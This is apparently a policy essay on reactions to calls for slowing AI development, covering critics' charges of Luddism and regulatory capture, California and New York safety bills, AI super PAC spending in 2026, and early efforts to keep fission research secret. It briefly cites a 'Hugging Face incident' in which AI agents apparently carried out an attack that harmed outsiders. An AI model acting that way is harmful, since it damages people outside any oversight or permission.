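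Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he was defending his employer's position. But Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support it too, since reading about extinction did not make people care less about bias or misinformation. The effect on busy policymakers remains uncertain. A minister who holds a summit on extinction may have one day less to work on facial recognition, and an experiment on newspaper readers can't measure that.

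### Panics, Baptists and bootleggers

Some critics had a theory about technology scares long before anyone called for a pause on AI. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center in Virginia, published an article on "technopanics" in 2013, mostly about the internet. He argued that people exaggerate the dangers of each new medium and then demand precautions that do more harm than the medium would. People have overreacted to new media in the past, but the theory offers no way to tell a false alarm from a true one, because early warnings of both kinds sound alike.

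In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied to AI a distinction from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers wanted less competition. In Andreessen's version, sincere believers in AI risk were the Baptists, and the heads of AI companies who wanted regulation were the bootleggers. He expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted.

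In October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which named existential risk, technology ethics and the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress. He wrote that slowing AI would cost lives that AI could have saved, and called those deaths a form of murder. Within five months, he had accused AI's critics of panic, hostility to progress and self-interest. A person can consistently make all three accusations, but each needs different evidence. A critic who says a company wants a rule for its own advantage has to show who gains from the rule, which isn't necessary when calling someone an enemy of progress.

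### Clark, Sacks and the superintelligence statement

In May 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, said that Amodei kept turning reasonable concerns into sensational headlines. Sacks agreed that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but he saw no evidence to justify the level of alarm and suspected a hidden agenda. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that admires Sacks, collects these and later remarks.

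That October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine and said he was deeply afraid. He asked people to listen to one another and to press AI companies for more information, but he did not call for a slowdown. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups. The Luddite Award had also been a response to warnings about AI.

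Amodei answered that Anthropic had backed a California safety law whose main requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This is a fairly strong reply to the claim about start-ups, since a rule that exempts small companies is unlikely to crush them. But Anthropic could still gain subtler advantages, such as a say in how officials interpret the rules.

About a week after the exchange, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They had no obvious commercial motive or dislike of technology in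 common. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow AI later if necessary, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei and Clark among them, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

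Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) did ask, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was now speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training.

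Amodei had not supported the earlier pause. He wrote that it "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He also wrote that Anthropic's warnings had already led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

The Indian Express collected the first replies. Altman agreed the same day and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. A day later he added that companies didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right and promoted his own plan for a standards body. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that he reposted his own message from 2023 to show that he had been warning about AI for years. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators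 but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster and prevent a handful of companies from controlling it.

Support from rivals makes it less likely that Amodei simply wanted to slow everyone except Anthropic. It does not answer the objection from Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company in Canada. Gomez called the plan "a cartel by any other name" because it would let a few dominant companies write the rules for everyone. All the leading companies, whichever is ahead, could gain from rules that keep smaller ones out. Gomez had a point, since Amodei had asked for relief from competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Gomez also had a stake in the matter, because Cohere competes with the leading companies.

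Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, objected to secrecy more than to slowing down. He wrote that a few labs could not solve AI safety in private, and his company asked to join Anthropic's evaluators.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the labs, had said at a conference the week before that they were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. A slowdown could reduce demand for his chips, so he wasn't neutral either.

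### "Go ahead"

Sacks, who had left his White House job but chaired the president's council of science advisers, surprised some people by telling OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down. In a post that appears in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he argued that the two companies set the pace themselves and could slow down without a law. He told them to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. Caution was good business, he said, because customers prefer predictable products and the companies could face huge claims for damages if their models enabled a serious cyberattack. He wrote that they would earn goodwill if they slowed down voluntarily, and that if they didn't, everyone would know the call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

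Sacks accused them of self-interest but agreed that they had good reason to be careful. He preferred pacing to Senator Bernie Sanders's position, which he summed up as "shut it all down", and thought a slower pace would allow a more intelligent discussion of regulation. This may be a small example of the positive radical flank effect, though nobody can tell whether Sacks would have been harsher without Sanders.

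OpenAI and Anthropic don't make up the whole frontier, which weakens his argument. If they slow down and others don't, the selection worry applies to them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted companies to agree on standards voluntarily while legislators worked on a law, and hoped that embedded evaluators would show whether each company was following the standards. Sacks's alternative relied on competitors restraining themselves without such a check.

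### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up. He said "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed the growing opposition to AI on "very negative forces". According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Chinese officials also criticized the proposal, associating it with a "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned fearmongering and "malicious competition".

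Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese companies. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Each government's reply seems to confirm the other side's claim that it won't stop, but because Amodei's plan did not offer China equal terms, Beijing's reply is weak evidence of how it would answer a proposal that bound both countries equally.

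Later in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The agreement shows that hostile public replies don't rule out some cooperation, though it is far from a slowdown.

John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down only works if each side believes the other will do the same. Many supporters of a mutual slowdown would agree.

### The November essay

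On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced systems generally. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic had also slowed somewhat on its own, delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days before using new frontier models to help build later ones. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits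 on how far superintelligence could surpass humans.

The delay earned Anthropic little goodwill from its conservative critics, though it should have earned some by the test Sacks had set in September. In Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a columnist claimed that the auditors Amodei wanted would all have ties to Anthropic, its founders or its investors, and that the regulation he sought would put his own associates in charge of the industry. The column repeats the accusation without proving it, but it does raise a practical question about auditors' independence. Congress could address this by barring evaluators who have taken money from the companies they inspect.

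Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, so suspicious readers could take the essay as an advertisement for a product so powerful that its development needs to be slowed. However, a company that mainly wants to please new shareholders has little reason to announce that its next product will be late.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the argument of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that rules aimed only at the leading labs would let those labs write the rules and shut out newcomers. Sacks had complained in 2025 that regulation backed by Anthropic was hurting start-ups. If rules for all companies burden small ones, and rules for only large companies protect them from competition, then no regulation Anthropic supports could clear it of the charge that it is holding back smaller competitors.

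The same article points out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October. Amodei had called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. Anthropic won't lose all six weeks, since its smaller research projects continued, but it will still lose some time because it chose to wait.

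Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts expected his plan would not affect the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, who had joined Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence, replied that "laws are better" than blog posts. These critics wanted a stricter slowdown, so their replies are not evidence that the essay had discredited AI safety.

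### What a motive can show

The critics agree that AI companies profit from alarm but disagree about how. The editors of *Nature* thought alarm helped companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Sacks thinks it helps Anthropic by bringing in regulation. Huang thinks it helps sell security products. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that a company which says its technology could destroy civilisation is also telling investors how powerful that technology is. They call this an inverted moral panic because they think the companies are exaggerating the danger from their own products, whereas in an ordinary moral panic authorities exaggerate the danger from a group of outsiders.

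More than one of these could be true, but alarm can't both weaken and strengthen the case for regulation in the same legislature at the same time. A person's motive for giving a warning also doesn't show that the warning is false. Price advised institutions to ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn of danger, unless those motives affect how far anyone can trust the advice. Here they sometimes do, because when only Anthropic reports that its models are becoming dangerous, readers have to trust a company that may gain from saying so. That matters less for the Hugging Face incident, since the attack hit outsiders and independent investigators examined it.

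### Attacks on property

Some opponents of AI have damaged property. Luccioni and LaCroix describe activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals who wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They note that some media outlets called such damage physical violence.

Their own paper shows how such acts can affect the reputation of peaceful critics. They treat these acts as an extreme case of wider public resistance, and cite both the graffiti at Mila and lawful protesters' posters as evidence that people don't know exactly what they oppose. They are critics of the AI industry making an academic point about language, but a politician could make the same connection to dismiss anyone who asks for a slowdown.

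It is unclear whether politicians or companies have linked calls to slow AI with vandalism on any scale. The main objections to Amodei's essays were about money, regulation and China. It would also be odd to link him to vandals who want to burn down data centres, because his company depends on data centres. Protest groups that call for a ban are much more exposed to that association. Experiments on radical tactics suggest that such attacks would reduce support for the groups responsible more than support for the cause.

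### From Luddites to lobbyists

Self-interest has replaced Luddism as the main accusation in the best-known disputes. In 2016, ITIF gave Musk and Hawking a Luddite Award for their warnings. By 2026, Sacks, Gomez, Huang and the conservative press were mostly asking who would profit. These prominent examples are not a representative sample. A better test would classify several hundred replies by date, objection and who made the call.

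The shift from calling people Luddites to accusing them of regulatory capture probably has more to do with who was asking for a slowdown than with the critics. In 2015 and 2023 most of the well-known signatories were scientists with little to gain from regulation, so a charge of regulatory capture wouldn't have fit most of them. By 2026 the leading callers ran some of the most valuable companies in the world, and "Luddite" doesn't fit them. Musk has faced both charges. Critics called him a Luddite in 2016 and suspected his commercial motives in 2023.

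Critics still use the older insult, "Luddite", against other people. In June 2026 David Friedberg, an investor who advises the White House, called the fear that AI will destroy jobs a "Luddite idea", as Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) reports. If the criticism changed because different people began calling for a slowdown, we should expect critics to keep calling students and opponents of data centres Luddites while accusing executives of greed.

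Most of the leading critics had taken their positions before the calls that they attacked.

| Critic | Earlier position | Reply to a later call or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson (ITIF) | January 2015: attacks "neo-Luddites" over modified crops, apps and smart meters | January 2016: gives the Luddite Award to AI "alarmists" |
| Ng | 2015: compares fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars | 2023: calls the six-month pause a terrible idea |
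| Bender and Gebru | 2021: warn of the present harms of large language models | 2023: say the pause letter ignores present harms |
| Gomez | 2023: contrasts doomsday scenarios with immediate risks | September 2026: calls the companies' plan a cartel |
| Sacks | 2025: accuses Anthropic of exaggeration and regulatory capture | September 2026: suspects another bid for regulatory capture |

Atkinson's earlier position comes from ITIF's (2015) announcement launching the award, and Gomez's comes from Swoboda and colleagues' account of his remarks around the first AI Safety Summit. Gomez moved from the distraction argument to the charge of self-interest, but he was a critic throughout.

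The calls therefore don't seem to have created these opponents, although they gave them a reason to speak and a larger audience. But this evidence is biased toward famous people, whose earlier views are on record. If the calls have reduced support for AI safety among less prominent people, such as a legislative assistant who quietly stopped reading about it after the 2023 letter, a search through public statements would miss that.

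Some prominent people have moved from criticism to support. Elon Musk, once a vocal critic of Anthropic, now backs the plan of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei thought the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense, but he now calls for slower progress. He attributes the change to AI's recent acceleration and the Hugging Face incident, not to that letter.

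## Lobbying, elections and legislation after AI safety campaigns

Unlike most critics of a slowdown, AI companies and their investors can hire lobbyists and pay for election campaigns, and they have done a great deal of both since 2024. This spending hurts AI safety if it leaves the law weaker than it would have been without the safety campaigns. Nobody can observe what the law would have been, but the current law can be compared with earlier law, and each bill with the version the governor signed.

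### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored it. The final text covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. It also required a yearly outside audit.

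SB 1047 was, in a broad sense, a call for a slowdown because it made the release of new models conditional on safety, though it did not limit the pace of AI development.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed California's SB 1047. So did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. Others feared the bill would hurt open models, which anyone can download and modify, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Some opponents claimed that developers could go to prison. That claim exaggerated a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state in certain documents, and Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the clause in August.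 Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not call the bill's supporters alarmists. He may have had reasons that he left out of the message, such as the AI industry's large role in California's economy.

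### What SB 53 kept

Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener put much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, sponsored in the state assembly by Alex Bores, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with large amendments.

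| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
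| Largest fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine, later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

Both states dropped the ban on releasing risky models but kept the requirement to publish a safety plan. In California, for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53.

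SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, but before 2025 California had no law on catastrophic risks from AI. Safety advocates therefore lost a year and their strongest provisions to the veto, but ended up no worse off than when they started. SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 by making it look moderate. In the experiments on radical flanks, an extreme agenda didn't help moderates in this way, but those experiments tested the public's reactions. A governor who has just vetoed a popular bill may be more eager for a milder one.

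### A change of language in 2025

The federal government did weaken its AI safety rules. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also suggested that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would mainly benefit those companies.

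This is about the clearest example of the backlash people worry about, since a senior official treated concern about safety as a weakness while his government was removing safety rules. But the Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to revoke Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". Trump might well have revoked it even if nobody had asked for a pause.

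Days after the Paris summit, Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Labour had been in office since July 2024, so a change of government can't explain the decision. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This set back researchers concerned with some of AI's present harms, while work on catastrophic misuse continued. Ministers may have wanted to please Washington or attract investment, or they may have found security easier to defend than safety.

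In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both governments stopped using the word "safety" but kept much of the testing, although the American centre, with "innovation" now in its name, may be slower to publish results that embarrass a company.

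### Attempts to override the states

With no federal law on frontier AI, state laws mattered more, and opponents tried to have the federal government override them, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add a similar clause to a defence bill failed at the end of the year.

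Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress decided otherwise. But the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage states from passing more.

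The ten-year clause would have covered laws on faked images and algorithmic discrimination as well as laws on catastrophic risk. Many of the people who defeated it, including Republican governors and children's campaigners, had little interest in superintelligence. Their opposition made the resistance harder to dismiss as alarmism, but it also means safety advocates can't take much of the credit.

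### Leading the Future

Investors and executives who wanted pre-emption also prepared for the November 2026 elections. In August 2025 they started Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists three contributions that made up nearly all the committee's money for 2025: $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

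The filing shows total receipts of $50.3 million, but by February 2026 the group was claiming more than $125 million, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Pledges and money held by affiliates may explain the difference. *Leading the Future*, Citation Needed's tracker based on official filings, reports that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave another $12.5 million that month.

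Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates of both parties and punish hostile ones. Leading the Future supported Democrats through a committee named Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, ran issue campaigns without having to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and that a watchdog accused it of breaking disclosure rules.

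### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. Hochul had not yet signed his RAISE Act. The group's leaders said that state laws like his would "slow American progress" and help China win the race for AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports that Bores had already made concessions. He consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill and dropped outside audits because, he said, the industry refused to accept them.

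Hochul signed the act that December. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, celebrated it as a victory over "big-money opposition from Big Tech super PACs". But her amendments had brought the act close to SB 53. She said she wanted the two states to share a standard, which partly addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. She may also have been responding to Trump's executive order, signed the week before, or to the super PAC's money. Each of these was a reason to weaken the act, so which of them mattered can't be inferred from its final text.

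The advertisements against Bores often had nothing to do with AI safety. One $1 million ad attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which sells data software to governments. This suggests that the group did not expect voters to dislike him for regulating AI.

A rival network, Public First, defended Bores. It favoured stricter rules and was led by Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. On 23 June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, with 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39.

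Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million on his behalf, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). The candidates' views on Israel were also a major issue. The super PAC could claim to have punished a candidate for writing a safety law, but Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so the district did not elect an opponent of such laws.

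The attack also hurt Leading the Future, a kind of backlash that safety advocates who worry about provoking the industry seldom consider. Bores used the attack to raise money, and he later told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million after many of OpenAI's employees objected. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

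### The elections of November 2026

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, in response to it. Dario Amodei gave one of its super PACs $1 million of his own money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit connected with the Public First network, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees more of its other money for campaigns.

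| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Bores race | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit, and the figure for Public First is self-reported. Citation Needed gives a lower total for Leading the Future, $37.3 million, because it counts only money spent for or against particular candidates.

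Leading the Future won a larger share of its races mainly because it chose easy ones. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to closely contested races in the general election. By then AI was so unpopular that open support from the industry could hurt a candidate.

South Carolina was the exception. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline."

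The safety side had some successes. Wiener won the San Francisco seat in Congress that Pelosi was giving up. Public First had sent $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, formed in June to oppose industry money and spent more than $1 million against two candidates, who both lost.

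Warnings about catastrophe deserve little of the credit for these results. Voters were angry about data centres, electricity bills and jobs. Democrats took control of Congress, with large gains even in conservative states, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that many of them won because of the national swing. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost, which suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. The elections are much better evidence that regulating AI didn't ruin politicians than that demanding a slowdown helped them.

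The winning candidates do not clearly side with the groups that paid for their advertisements. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who ended up supporting state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, called for federal guardrails. But money can buy access as well as votes, and blocking a federal law takes far less support than passing one. Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, said after the elections that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats' gains do not change that requirement, and the two networks still disagree about whether a national law should override state laws.

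### Binding laws and a voluntary accord

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed an AI law, SB 315, and California has passed another, SB 813. SB 813 began as a proposal to let state-supervised private bodies certify models as reasonably safe, and to give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. That approach would reward companies for accepting inspection, whereas SB 1047 relied mostly on the threat of penalties.

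On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in Washington. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Outside audits were among the provisions that lost SB 1047 its support in 2024, but even Meta, which had opposed the bill, agreed to them in the accord. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

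The president's promise is also notable because he had rejected a slowdown earlier that month. It followed the Hugging Face attack, weeks of public demands from AI executives and a summer of anger about data centres, and came five weeks before an election. Any of these could have persuaded him that he needed to be seen doing something. Companies may instead have signed because a voluntary promise can reduce the pressure for a law.

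State and federal AI safety law have moved in opposite directions since 2023. Several states that had no binding rules now have them, though those in California and New York are weaker than their first drafts. The federal government has fewer binding rules than it did then, and a voluntary accord partly fills the gap.

### Did the safety campaigns cause the opposition?

There is some evidence linking AI safety campaigns to the industry's later election spending. SB 1047 had a sponsor from the safety movement, and Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's main opponents, became the largest donor to the super PAC Leading the Future a year later. The super PAC first targeted a politician who had written another safety bill. Its donors may have learned from SB 1047 that such bills could reach a governor's desk and concluded that they needed an organisation to stop them.

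Industries fight regulation whether or not anyone has warned of human extinction. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million in the 2026 elections, about three times as much as Leading the Future, although nobody had called for a pause on cryptocurrency. Technology companies also opposed the Colorado law that Rutinel helped to write, which deals with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and doesn't limit how fast anyone can develop a model. AI companies would probably have lobbied against state laws that differed from one another and exposed them to fines even if nobody had warned about extinction.

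The fate of individual provisions is more informative. Companies that only wanted to avoid expense would have resisted each requirement roughly in proportion to its cost, while companies that especially feared being made to stop would have resisted the release ban hardest. The ban disappeared in both states, which fits the second explanation, but it may also have been the most expensive provision, because it could have kept a finished model off the market. New York was also copying California by the end, so the two states are closer to one example than two.

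A better test would divide several hundred state AI bills into those that could delay a model and those that could not, then compare how much lobbying each group attracted and how many of its bills became law. Researchers would have to account for cost, which party controlled the state and how many AI companies it had. Much of the information is already public, because most states require lobbyists to register and many require them to name the bills they work on.

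## Five earlier attempts to hold back dangerous research

Polls and elections show how people react to calls for a slowdown, but not who continues the work when others hold back. Older fields have a longer record of attempts at restraint. Since 1939, scientists and governments have tried to restrain research on nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, biological weapons, heritable changes to human genes and the artificial cooling of the planet. The same questions apply to each attempt: who stopped, who continued and how careful they were, whether the work became secret, and whether those who had asked for restraint lost standing.

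### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, asked his colleagues for secrecy rather than a halt to research. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists thought his reaction unworkable and disliked the idea of secret science. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, uses letters and interviews to trace what happened when Szilard tried again.

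In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released two or more new neutrons, the reaction might spread through a mass of uranium and cause an explosion. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep any such finding from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" He called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at about 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

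Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February, promising to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Fermi had just found the same thing. Fermi wanted to publish too, but agreed to hold back the Columbia papers because most of the colleagues who met to discuss it opposed publication. On 31 March Szilard's friends asked Joliot to withhold his further results. Prominent British physicists soon promised to support the plan, as did a rival team in Washington, and Niels Bohr went along with it although he doubted it would work.

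Joliot refused because he believed in open science and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the agreement. He also doubted that papers passed privately around four countries could be kept from the Germans. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and Weart thought a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. An American press release had also given the false impression that the Washington team had already announced the French discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, also attributes the refusal to an early American disclosure, but identifies it as a letter in *Physical Review*.

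On 22 April the French published their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so they made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research programmes. As in the unilateralist's curse, one group undid the restraint of all the others, even though only the teams in Paris and New York had been doing this experiment.

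Secrecy might still have gained only a little time. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although few people had analysed it closely.

Physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once the war began that September. In the United States, Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design in February 1940 and persuaded others to do the same. One was Louis Turner of Princeton, who had worked out that a reactor could produce the element later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process without seeing its importance, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled everything that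 American physicists published on the subject, with no order from the government. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, so they would not lose credit.

Szilard's 1939 plan had offered much the same protection. But by the summer of 1940 France was collapsing, and people who would have opposed censorship six months earlier now accepted it. Nobody stopped the research itself. Szilard had been pressing the American government to support it since 1939, partly because he feared Germany would get a bomb first.

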